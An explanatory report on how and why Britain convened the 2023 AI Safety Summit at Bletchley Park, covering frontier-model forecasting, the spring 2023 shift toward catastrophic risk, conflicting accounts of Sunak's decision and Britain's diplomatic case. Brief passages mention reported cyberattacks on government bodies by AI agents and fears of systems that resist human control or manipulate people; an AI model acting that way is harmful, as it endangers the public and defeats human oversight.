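# Why and how Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023

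## What the summit was and what came before it

The AI Safety Summit was a two-day international meeting on the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The British government, under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023): heads of government, ministers, AI company executives, academics and members of civil society groups. The European Union and 28 countries took part, including the United States and China. The summit focused on "frontier AI", by which the hosts meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then existing.

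The meeting had four results. All 28 countries and the EU agreed a joint statement on the risks of frontier AI, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). A smaller group of governments and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release, under the terms in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries present also backed an expert report on the current science of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. South Korea agreed to co-host a small online summit within six months, and France agreed to hold a full one after a year, as ministers told MPs in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

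Matt Clifford, one of the two envoys who prepared the summit for Sunak, went through the same four results with MPs on 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He put a less tangible result ahead of them, getting AI safety onto the international agenda at all. He said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy with that as the main outcome.

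### The technology in 2023

Frontier AI in 2023 consisted mainly of large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it word by word. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, released a week before the summit, explained how developers build these models. They first run a model through millions or billions of documents. The model predicts each next word, at first randomly, and the training procedure then adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to reduce the error. This stage, pre-training, takes most of the computing power, or "compute", and produces most of the model's core abilities. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on carefully chosen examples so that it behaves as they and their users want. Models learn to translate and write code by predicting text that contains translations and code, without developers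 writing rules for either task.

The wider public came to know the technology through ChatGPT, a language model with a simple chat interface that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. The news site DIGIT credits the release with setting off a surge of interest in AI and intensifying the debate over how to regulate it.

GPT-4, a stronger model, followed in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its results on exams designed for people. On a simulated American bar exam, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213. OpenAI placed GPT-4's score in the top tenth of candidates and GPT-3.5's in the bottom tenth. On an advanced school calculus exam, the grade rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. Both models ranked below the fifth percentile in competitive programming. GPT-4 also still made up facts and made reasoning errors.

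GPT-4's famous bar exam ranking was too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez, who pointed out that the ranking compared GPT-4 with February candidates in Illinois, many of whom were retaking the exam after failing it in July. British officials gave more weight to the gap between the two models, which OpenAI had released only months apart, than to GPT-4's rank among human candidates.

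### Why nobody could say what the next model would do

Clifford told the committee that more investment produced more capable systems, but that neither the government nor the developers could predict what a new system would be able to do, particularly in specific domains. This was his argument for holding the summit quickly.

Solid evidence showed that average performance followed a pattern. OpenAI fitted a curve to small models: L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the compute used in training, L is the model's error at predicting the next word, c is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants. The company forecast GPT-4's final error with high accuracy using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

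Individual skills were harder to predict. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) gave the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3 models in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the model with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%. They compared the problem to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. One task is a small part of what a model does, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average improves smoothly. They also noted that even after training, developers may not discover an ability until somebody happens to ask for it, because users can type anything.

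Officials acknowledged in *Frontier AI* that there was already dispute over how much of this suddenness was real. Some of it can come from how tests are scored, because steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability when a model gets credit only for fully correct answers. For example, if sums have three-digit answers, a model that gets 20% of digits right will solve 0.8% of sums, one that gets 43% right will solve 8%, and one that gets 93% right will solve 80%.

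OpenAI had also forecast one practical skill. Before GPT-4's training ended, the company registered predictions of how well the model would do on a set of programming problems, and most were close. Clifford's claim was therefore too sweeping if it covered every ability. But OpenAI's method needed problems that every smaller model could solve at least occasionally, because very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. It could not predict a skill that the smaller models lacked altogether, which was the kind of surprise the British government feared. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition of the report commissioned at the Bletchley summit, still lists unpredictable new capabilities among the technical obstacles to managing AI risk. Researchers have made some progress on a small scale. *Capability Emergence Can Be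 Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts of when one internal mechanism will form during a language model's training.

Rising investment in AI models made the question urgent. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, that it was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion. He had to rely on rumour because OpenAI kept the model's size, hardware and training compute secret, citing competition and safety.

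Clifford's starting figure for GPT-4 has held up well. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the chips and energy for the model's final training run at $40 million, and finds that estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. The multiple he predicted is less well supported. The paper finds that costs have grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which gives a little under sixfold over two years. But it also cites the chief executive of Anthropic as expecting single runs to cost close to a billion dollars in 2024, about 17 times Clifford's figure for GPT-4. The bottom of Clifford's range was a reasonable forecast, but the top looks too high.

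### Sherpas, communiqués and treaties

Heads of government do little of the drafting at a summit. Each appoints a personal representative to negotiate with the others beforehand. Diplomats call these representatives sherpas, after the Himalayan mountain guides. Clifford called himself and his fellow envoy, Jonathan Black, sherpas.

Sherpas usually produce a communiqué, a statement that all the participants have agreed. Negotiators often argue over the wording until hours before publication, according to Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*. At other meetings, such as the G8 summits of 2002 to 2006, the host leader issued a summary of the discussion instead. Bletchley produced both kinds of text. The Declaration was a communiqué in this sense, while the testing agreement came out as a chair's statement, Britain's own record of what the session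 had concluded. Even well-placed observers confused which governments had joined which text. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credited 28 governments with the commitment on testing, although his organisation, the Carnegie Endowment, had a seat in the closing session. The official text names ten countries and the EU.

Neither text is a treaty. A treaty binds states in international law, and in Britain MPs have 21 days to oppose one before the government ratifies it. Governments can also reach non-binding agreements, which the UK Parliament's guide to procedure says "make political not legal commitments". *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, from the country's foreign ministry, likewise says that such texts create no legal rights or obligations of their own. Clifford told MPs that the Declaration created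 no formal obligations beyond being a public statement, and that the parties to the testing agreement could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". A government that breaks this kind of promise risks embarrassment, but no court can force it to comply. Their lack of legal force had a practical advantage, since 28 countries would hardly have concluded a treaty on a new technology in five months.

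### The forums that already existed

Several international bodies with different powers were discussing AI before Britain proposed a summit. In September 2023, the UK government promised to build on their work.

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies whose leaders meet every year, with the EU attending. It is small enough to agree political texts quickly. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, its members used the Hiroshima AI Process to write guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy market economies, collects evidence and drafts policy guidance. The larger G20 later drew on the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI when it agreed its own principles. The Global Partnership on AI, which had close ties to the OECD, concentrated on applied research and practical projects.

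The United Nations had the widest reach. UNESCO, its cultural and scientific agency, had produced a recommendation on AI ethics that applied to more countries than any comparable text, and shortly before the summit the UN appointed a panel of experts to advise on governing AI. Clifford worried about relying on that panel because he thought UN processes were traditionally slow. Of all these bodies, only the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was negotiating a binding treaty on AI. China belonged to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

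### The people

Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, the third Conservative to hold the office that year, without having fought a general election as leader. His party trailed Labour heavily in the polls throughout 2023, and the law required an election by January 2025. In February 2023 he created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that organised the summit. The other main figures were:

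- Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, who ran DSIT and chaired the ministers' discussions on the second day.
- James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, who argued in the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* that no country could solve AI's challenges alone.
- Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, who chaired a session on priorities up to 2028, according to the roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).
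- Matt Clifford, envoy, chief executive of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chair of a public research funding agency.
- Jonathan Black, envoy, a former deputy national security adviser and G7 and G20 sherpa, whose appointment alongside Clifford came in the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*.
- Ian Hogarth, whom DIGIT describes as a technology investor and entrepreneur, chair of the Taskforce, the government's new AI testing team.
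- Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official for digital technologies, who gave evidence to MPs alongside Clifford.
- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, who agreed to lead the science report.

### Timeline, March to November 2023

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. Five days later he was due to pitch Britain as the home of AI regulation, according to Alliance News's *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023). The organisers had less than five months between the announcement and the opening session.

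| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI releases GPT-4. The British government publishes a white paper on regulating AI. |
| April | The government launches the Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. |
| May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. G7 leaders discuss AI at Hiroshima. |
| 30 May | Leading experts warn that AI could endanger humanity in ways comparable to pandemics or nuclear weapons. |
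| 7 June | The UK government announces a summit for the autumn, during Sunak's visit to Washington. |
| 12 June | Sunak opens London Tech Week. |
| July | Britain convenes the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI. |
| 10 August | The UK government names Clifford and Black as envoys. The summit still has no confirmed dates. |
| 24 August | The UK government announces the venue and the dates. |
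| 4 September | The UK government publishes five objectives, and the envoys begin talks with countries and companies. |
| 25 October | Officials release the discussion paper on frontier AI. |
| 26 October | Sunak gives a speech on the risks and benefits of AI. |
| 27 October | Seven AI companies publish their safety policies, and the government publishes a guide to safety practices. |
| Late October | The White House issues an executive order on AI, and the G7 releases its code of conduct. |
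| 1 November | The summit opens. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration. |
| 2 November | Governments and companies agree the testing statement. The countries present back the science report. |
| 8 November | Clifford and Mian answer questions from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. |
| 9 November | DSIT reports the results to Parliament. |

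## How catastrophic risk reached Downing Street in spring 2023

The British government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023 and announced the summit ten weeks later, on 7 June. In March, ministers left catastrophic risk to a monitoring team that had not yet been set up. By June they were citing a danger to humanity as a reason to bring governments together. Public documents date the change closely, but explanations of it depend on participants' later accounts, which conflict.

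### The March white paper

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (formal policy statement) from Michelle Donelan's department, proposed regulating AI without a new AI regulator and, at first, without any new law. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and financial services, would apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Ministers expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, but said they would drop the idea if the system worked without it.

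The department wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It argued that a chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice. Most of its examples of harm came from particular uses: a credit-scoring tool that learns from biased data, an assistant that recommends a dangerous activity it found online, fake pornographic video. A regulator responsible for one sector can deal with many such cases, but it is less well placed to deal with a danger that comes from the model itself and is present in every sector where the model is used.

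Officials wrote that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that researchers had reached no consensus on how such models worked or what risks they posed. They still judged specific regulatory action "premature" and thought it might stifle innovation. But they raised the possibility of tracking the compute developers used for training, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

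The main text mentions existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, only once. Officials listed "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" alongside biosecurity as examples of unlikely but severe dangers that a central team would monitor. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The next paragraph explained that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. The timetable was also slow. The department planned to have a first version of all its central functions, and a draft register of AI risks, in spring 2024 at the earliest, a year after publication.

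The white paper was also partly out of date when it appeared. The department had based it on a consultation that closed on 26 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out two weeks before publication.

### Public warnings in March and April

While the department was finishing its white paper, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, wrote an open letter dated 22 March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed it, but the heads of the three leading laboratories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) did not. Newspapers around the world covered the letter on 29 March, the day the white paper was published.

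Ian Hogarth, who had invested in Anthropic, made a related argument in the Financial Times on 13 April, in an essay called *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. He argued that a few companies were racing to build such a system without enough understanding or public oversight, and that governments should step in.

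The government made Hogarth chair of the Taskforce in June. Ministers were evidently comfortable with someone who held these views, but the appointment came after the summit announcement, so it is weak evidence that his essay prompted the decision to hold the summit. Officials mentioned neither the essay nor the pause letter in their statements of 24 May and 7 June. Britain also did not adopt the remedies proposed in the essay and letter, since it asked no company to stop or slow its training of new models.

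### From Hiroshima to Washington

The G7 leaders discussed AI at their summit in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, joined by Chloe Smith, who was technology secretary during Donelan's maternity leave. According to the joint statement by Sunak and the three chief executives, which the UK government published that day as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The government's AI white paper, published eight weeks earlier, had mentioned existential risk as an example in a box about monitoring.

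The rest of the statement was more cautious. Sunak defended the white paper as a deliberately agile response. The chief executives described voluntary safety measures that their companies were considering, and agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. Both sides discussed "possible avenues for international collaboration", but the statement contained no proposal for a summit. Sunak said that AI safety would increasingly be an international effort, "as agreed at the G7", and that Britain was well placed to lead the discussion.

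The government had also broadened its description of the Taskforce's job. In the white paper, the Taskforce was to build British capability and help the country benefit from the technology. The May statement added that it would develop approaches to AI safety that could inform those of other countries.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the leading companies, signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the technology. Because the statement proposed no particular policy and had these companies' leaders behind it, Sunak could take up the warning without calling for a halt to anything or contradicting the firms whose cooperation he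 wanted.

Eight days later, the UK government included the warning among its official reasons for the summit. Near the top of its press release of 7 June, it said that dozens of leading experts had warned the week before that AI could "endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". It did not use the word "extinction". It also cited the G7 discussions and the Downing Street meeting.

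Sunak made the announcement during a visit to Washington to see President Biden. The government promised in its press release that countries, companies and researchers would agree safety measures "to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI". It gave few other details. The summit would take place "this autumn", but the government did not name a venue. It would consider the risks of AI "including frontier systems", a wider subject than the organisers eventually chose. Hassabis and Amodei supplied supportive quotations. The release also covered new scholarships for study in Britain and America, and a decision by Palantir, an American software company, to put its European AI headquarters in Britain.

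In his own quoted remarks, Sunak said that people had harnessed transformative technologies before and had to do so again, but he did not mention pandemics or nuclear weapons. He was more direct in a London speech on 12 June, quoted in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). He said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all", and announced that the three companies had promised early or priority access to their models.

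### Conflicting accounts of the 24 May meeting

TIME's article also contains a detailed account of the Downing Street meeting. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that, after a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. According to the article, he also invited them to the summit Britain was planning for November. The dates do not fit, though, because the declaration came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting.

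TIME's article seems to refer to the meeting of 24 May, because it places the speech of 12 June about three weeks later. The declaration cannot be the pause letter, because none of the three had signed it.

The account could still be accurate if all three chief executives had signed the extinction statement before they came to Downing Street, at least six days before its publication, and Downing Street had known. They were among its first signatories, so they must have agreed to it in advance, and somebody could have told Sunak. The article doesn't mention anyone doing so.

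It is more likely that the informants merged what Sunak asked on 24 May with what he asked after the extinction statement came out, since the article appeared twenty months after the meeting. The reference to November also looks like hindsight, because two weeks after the meeting the government could still promise only an autumn summit. The reporter may have added that detail, however. The joint statement confirms that the meeting covered existential threats, but it does not support the claim that the extinction statement prompted the discussion.

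Sunak gave his own account in 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said the three men had come to tell him that their technology was improving so quickly that it surprised even them, and that it would create new risks that political leaders would have to deal with during his time in office. He thought about this overnight, and the next day he told his staff that "we need to do something about this" and that world leaders needed a forum devoted to AI.

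The two versions differ on who raised the risks. The joint statement gives some support to Sunak's, because it describes the purpose of the meeting as discussing joint action on safe and responsible AI. If the visitors knew this beforehand, a question about risk should not have surprised them. Altman had told a US Senate committee about the dangers of AI eight days earlier. Sunak's memory is not perfect, however. He recalled that the only other time the three had appeared together was at a Congressional hearing, but Altman testified there without Hassabis or Amodei.

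They also differ on when the idea of a summit arose. If Sunak conceived it on the night of 24 May, he could not have invited anyone to it that day. His version leaves thirteen days between the first conversation with his staff and the announcement in Washington. The announcement included no date, venue or guest list, as one would expect of a plan that new. Sunak also remembered that people in government were nervous about organising an unprecedented kind of summit in about six months. He is the better witness to the timing of his own decision, since he is speaking on the record about something he did himself. But he was speaking three years later, and may have condensed weeks of discussion among officials into an idea that came to him in one night.

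The witnesses also have interests that may shape their accounts. Sunak was an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic by the time of the podcast, and his version presents the chief executives as responsible people who volunteered a warning. TIME's version is more flattering to Sunak because he catches the industry off guard. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* reports Clifford's own move to the company, and his recollections need similar care if they date from after it.

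### What changed the government's mind

New evidence about the technology is one possible explanation, though most of what ministers gained between the white paper and 7 June was testimony. GPT-4 was already public when the white paper appeared, and no company released a clearly stronger model before 7 June. The three company heads had seen unreleased work, so their surprise at its progress was informative. But Sunak had little means of checking what they said, because the government had only just launched its testing team. In his account of the meeting, he describes their warning but mentions no test results.

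The change may also have been less sudden than the documents suggest. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation based largely on anonymous interviews, describes a warning that Hinton gave Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. Officials had been worrying that chatbots might run amok and launch nuclear weapons. Hinton took that risk seriously but was more concerned about persuasion. He reportedly pointed out that Donald Trump had sent a crowd to the Capitol with tweets alone, and asked what a superintelligence could get people to do. If Dunn's dating is right, people close to the prime minister were discussing extreme risks while another part of government was still preparing the white paper, which barely mentioned them.

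The explanation that company heads persuaded Sunak has the best direct evidence. Sunak made the decision, and he names their visit as the moment that led to the summit. Dunn also reports that Altman met Sunak in early 2023 and played him a convincing deepfake of his own voice, and that Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. Soon after the summit, Clifford told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that DeepMind's presence in Britain mattered partly because it gave politicians access to people like Hassabis.

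The industry was divided, however. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI". Ministers therefore had to choose which companies to believe, and critics later accused them of listening too closely to a few. Sunak was also receptive, as he had worked in California and, by his own account, was already thinking about AI when he took office.

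Advisers such as Henry de Zoete, who had worked on the Vote Leave campaign and had links to Silicon Valley, helped to bring the two sides together. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he founded a start-up with backing from Y Combinator, the Californian investor that Altman once ran. Dunn reports that when de Zoete arrived in Downing Street, he told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

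This is the most specific evidence that an adviser made a difference, but its date is uncertain. Dunn puts de Zoete's arrival in 2022. The best-known White House meeting of this kind took place on 4 May 2023, when Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company. Either the executives had visited privately before then, or the episode took place in May 2023. If it was in May, the briefing de Zoete arranged could be the meeting of 24 May, which would fit Sunak's memory that the chief executives came to deliver a warning. The Oxford Martin School lists de Zoete as the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 but gives no starting date.

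Clifford's part in the decision is harder to establish. He writes on his website that he had earlier led the design work for the Taskforce, which places him close to the government's AI policy that spring. But he told ChinaTalk that he worked on the summit for only ten weeks, so he started well after the announcement. He attributed much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that there was "a limited window of time to act" and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it. Sunak has also said that a prime minister must drive AI policy personally. He told Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that a leader can push only a handful of priorities from Downing Street, and that AI should be one of them.

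The diplomatic opening better explains why Britain responded with a summit than why the summit's subject was catastrophe. Ministers already wanted an international role in March, when they wrote in the white paper that Britain had to act quickly to "continue to lead the international conversation on AI governance". The G7 then gave them a recent agreement to build on. Sunak recalled in Tools and Weapons that he saw a gap in the existing forums, because governments had developed nuclear weapons but private companies were developing AI, so the companies had to attend. Biden's support in Washington helped make the plan credible, and Sunak remembers a promise that the vice-president would attend.

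Dunn gives a less flattering reason for the same choice. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Britain had no foundation models of its own. In his view, Britain had no say in how the technology developed, so Sunak could only offer the country as a host for discussions. This does not explain why Sunak wanted those discussions to be about extreme risk.

A summit let Sunak take up that subject without giving up his March policy, because he could respond to public fear of AI while leaving companies' legal duties in Britain unchanged. Ministers had argued in the white paper that people would not use AI unless they trusted it, and on 24 May he repeated that its success depended on public confidence. In Delhi in February 2026, he said the first summit began with safety because there were new risks to avoid, but he still argued that no country would enjoy the benefits of AI if its citizens feared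 it (Digital Watch, *Keynote-Rishi Sunak*, 2026).

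## Why Britain thought it could lead, and why it chose Bletchley Park

When Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, reporters asked him why anyone should follow the lead of a "mid-size country" on AI regulation. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces*, he replied that the United States was the only other country to have brought together the three leading language-model companies, and that Britain was "the natural place to lead the conversation".

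Five days after the announcement, Sunak opened London Tech Week, an annual industry event. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told technology companies that good leadership was the main reason to choose Britain, and that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". Much of the speech was a pitch for investment, covering tax, visas and stock-market rules. The summit was the international part of a plan to make Britain "the best country in the world for tech".

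The government's case for British leadership came out in pieces, in announcements, speeches and Clifford's testimony and interviews. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Developers would release much stronger models in 2024, so governments had little time.
2. The risks of those models would cross borders, so no country could manage them alone.
3. Existing international bodies would move too slowly.
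4. Britain could move fast, and had enough expertise and contacts to get a hearing.
5. Britain could therefore bring the other governments and the companies together.

### The 2024 deadline

Clifford told ChinaTalk that in November 2023 the world was about to see "very powerful new models that come out in 2024", and he called the summit the calm before the storm. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) also thought that riskier models could arrive the following year. According to Carnegie, a well-regarded private-sector delegate suggested that between 2025 and 2030 new systems could behave in ways that people would struggle to control.

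Sceptics could reply that such forecasts came largely from companies with a product to promote. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill (2023) pointed out that people had over-hyped many recent technologies, and that Sunak's reputation would suffer if he turned out to have over-reacted. But Gill thought governments should prepare for unlikely disasters, as Covid had shown.

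Clifford's date was somewhat early. The models of 2024 were clearly better than GPT-4, especially at mathematics and programming, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The behaviour that the Carnegie delegate feared came later still. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes reports that AI agents from American laboratories had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. An error of a year or two only slightly weakens the case for talking early, but it does more to weaken the case for talking in November 2023, because with another year Britain could have settled its own policy first.

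Clifford later gave a diplomatic reason for the timing too. He told ChinaTalk that in late 2023 China felt well behind in AI, and American export controls on chips seemed to be working. A country that thinks it is ahead has less reason to join talks about restraint. Chinese confidence recovered within months, and he doubted that a summit in May 2024 would have achieved even the Bletchley Declaration, though he said this might be too pessimistic. He was speaking in hindsight, and ministers did not use this argument when they announced the summit.

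### Risks that cross borders

Sunak said at London Tech Week that "AI doesn't respect traditional national borders," and he compared the summit to COP, the annual UN climate conference. His point about borders is hard to dispute, because people anywhere can use a model over the internet, and once a developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), anyone can copy and run it.

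The comparison with COP is weaker. Every country emits greenhouse gases, whereas a handful of companies, most of them American, were building frontier AI. An agreement between those companies and Washington would have covered most of the development that worried Sunak. COP also rests on a treaty that nearly every state has joined, and the AI summit had no comparable treaty behind it.

Countries with no leading AI developers still had a reason to be invited, because they would live with the results. Researchers at the University of Cambridge warned against letting a club of rich countries develop AI and impose it on everyone else. That supports inviting a wide range of countries, but it doesn't establish that Britain should choose them.

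### Duplicating the G7 and the UN

The UK government promised from the start to build on the work of existing forums, and ministers did not publicly describe those forums as too slow. Clifford did make that complaint, about the UN. A critic could fairly ask why another meeting was needed. The EU and the United States were also discussing AI through a forum of their own, in talks that ITV News described as "already quite advanced", and the G7 published its code of conduct two days before the summit opened.

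Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He wrote that Britain had not bid against other countries to host it, as if it were the Olympic Games, so the alternative was no summit rather than a better one. He overstated this a little, since the G7 process was already running. But the G7 did not include China, and the talks between Brussels and Washington excluded everyone else. Bletchley's main contribution was to bring together both leading AI powers, a number of developing countries and the AI companies.

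The government also cited Brexit as a reason Britain could act "more quickly and agilely". Leaving the EU did free Britain from having to apply the EU's AI legislation, but EU members could host a summit too, as France did in February 2025.

### What a mid-sized country could offer

In its June announcement, the government ranked Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and said the country's AI industry employed 50,000 people and contributed £3.7 billion to the economy. It also mentioned the new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. At London Tech Week, Sunak said Britain had produced 134 "unicorns" (private start-ups worth over a billion dollars) in a decade and had four of the world's top ten universities. He also said his government was spending more on AI safety, through the Taskforce, than any other government.

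Clifford was more selective, crediting DeepMind's presence and Britain's leading universities, although academia mattered less in AI than in earlier scientific breakthroughs. He was most surprised by how unusual Britain was in building up expertise inside government. Britain's intelligence agencies were another advantage, because judging whether a model could help someone attack a network or build a weapon may require secret knowledge.

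These strengths gave Britain access to the companies, but little power over them. Of the three chief executives Sunak had brought together, two ran American companies and the third ran DeepMind, which Google owned. British law applies to what companies do or sell in Britain, but much frontier model training happens abroad. Breese describes a later court case in which the picture agency Getty Images accused the developer Stability AI of copying its images to train an image generator. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain, and it dropped that part of its claim.

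A government can still set conditions for selling a product in its market. Martin noted that the EU had already made American technology companies comply with rules they disliked. Britain had a much smaller market, and ministers had decided in March not to propose an AI law. Gill said Sunak was arguably trying "to run before it can walk", and questioned whether Britain could lead the development of a global position if it had not worked out its own. He also doubted that Britain could lead for long when the United States, the EU and China were all key players.

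Britain had no AI law of its own, and so no model to impose on its guests, which may have helped Sunak as a host. According to ITV News, some observers thought that Britain wanted to strike a balance between a relaxed American approach and a stricter European one. *AI Safety Summit: Can Britain write the AI rulebook?* (O'Sullivan, 2023), an article for the think tank Chatham House, recommended that Britain take on a problem-solving role.

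The government's premises therefore show that Britain could persuade other countries to meet and talk, which is a narrower claim than "leadership" suggests because it does not require the power to make them obey. The record supports this narrower claim. Alliance News reported that President Biden told Sunak in Washington that he was looking to him to "lead the effort" on international action. The Carnegie Endowment called the summit "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement" because Britain had attracted China, Brazil, India and Indonesia as well as its usual partners.

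### A conversation, a regulator or a "geographical home"

In June 2023, Sunak and those briefing for him mixed three ambitions. The first was to convene a conversation, and the second was to found an institution in Britain. Before Sunak met Biden, ITV News reported hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly. The third ambition was the vaguest. In his London Tech Week speech, Sunak said he wanted Britain to become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation as well as its intellectual home.

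Press reports mention the regulator and the laboratory, but the official announcement of 7 June and the speech of 12 June do not. Alliance News, which had seen part of the speech beforehand, interpreted it as positioning Britain as a potential home for a global regulator. Sunak had encouraged this reading by telling broadcasters that Britain was well placed to help develop a "global architecture for regulation". The idea of a laboratory also had support outside government. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, called for a British national laboratory to work with companies and other nations on the safe development of AI.

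By September ministers were pursuing only the conversation and some research cooperation. The five objectives that the UK government published that month were:

- a shared understanding of frontier risks;
- a process for further international collaboration;
- safety measures for individual organisations to take;
- possible areas for joint research, including testing and standards;
- a demonstration of how safe AI could do good.

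None of them mentioned a regulator or a shared laboratory. A global regulator with legal powers would have needed a treaty, and a laboratory would have needed members willing to pay for it. Britain had little time to prepare and no sign that Washington would put American companies under a foreign regulator. A week before the summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) said that the meeting would not produce a new international regulatory framework but could be an important first step.

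Clifford described the plan in similarly modest terms. He told ChinaTalk that the summit had a global layer, which the organisers had expected from the start to be "thin", and a layer of cooperation among Western countries, which was thick and getting thicker.

The nearest thing to an institution was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a national body that grew out of the Taskforce and was later renamed the AI Security Institute. The UK government (2024) said that countries around the world had since "raced to establish" testing bodies of their own. This imitation supports Sunak's hope of making Britain an intellectual home for AI safety, but it did less to make Britain a geographical home, because each new institute worked in its own country. The United States hosted the first meeting of the institutes' international network, in San Francisco in November 2024.

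### The choice of Bletchley Park

On 24 August the UK government announced that it would hold the summit at Bletchley Park. The wartime codebreakers there read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, and from 1944 they used Colossus, an early electronic computer designed by the engineer Tommy Flowers. Donelan said the setting would "reaffirm our historic leadership in overseeing the development of new technologies". Cleverly traced the origins of modern AI to the site.

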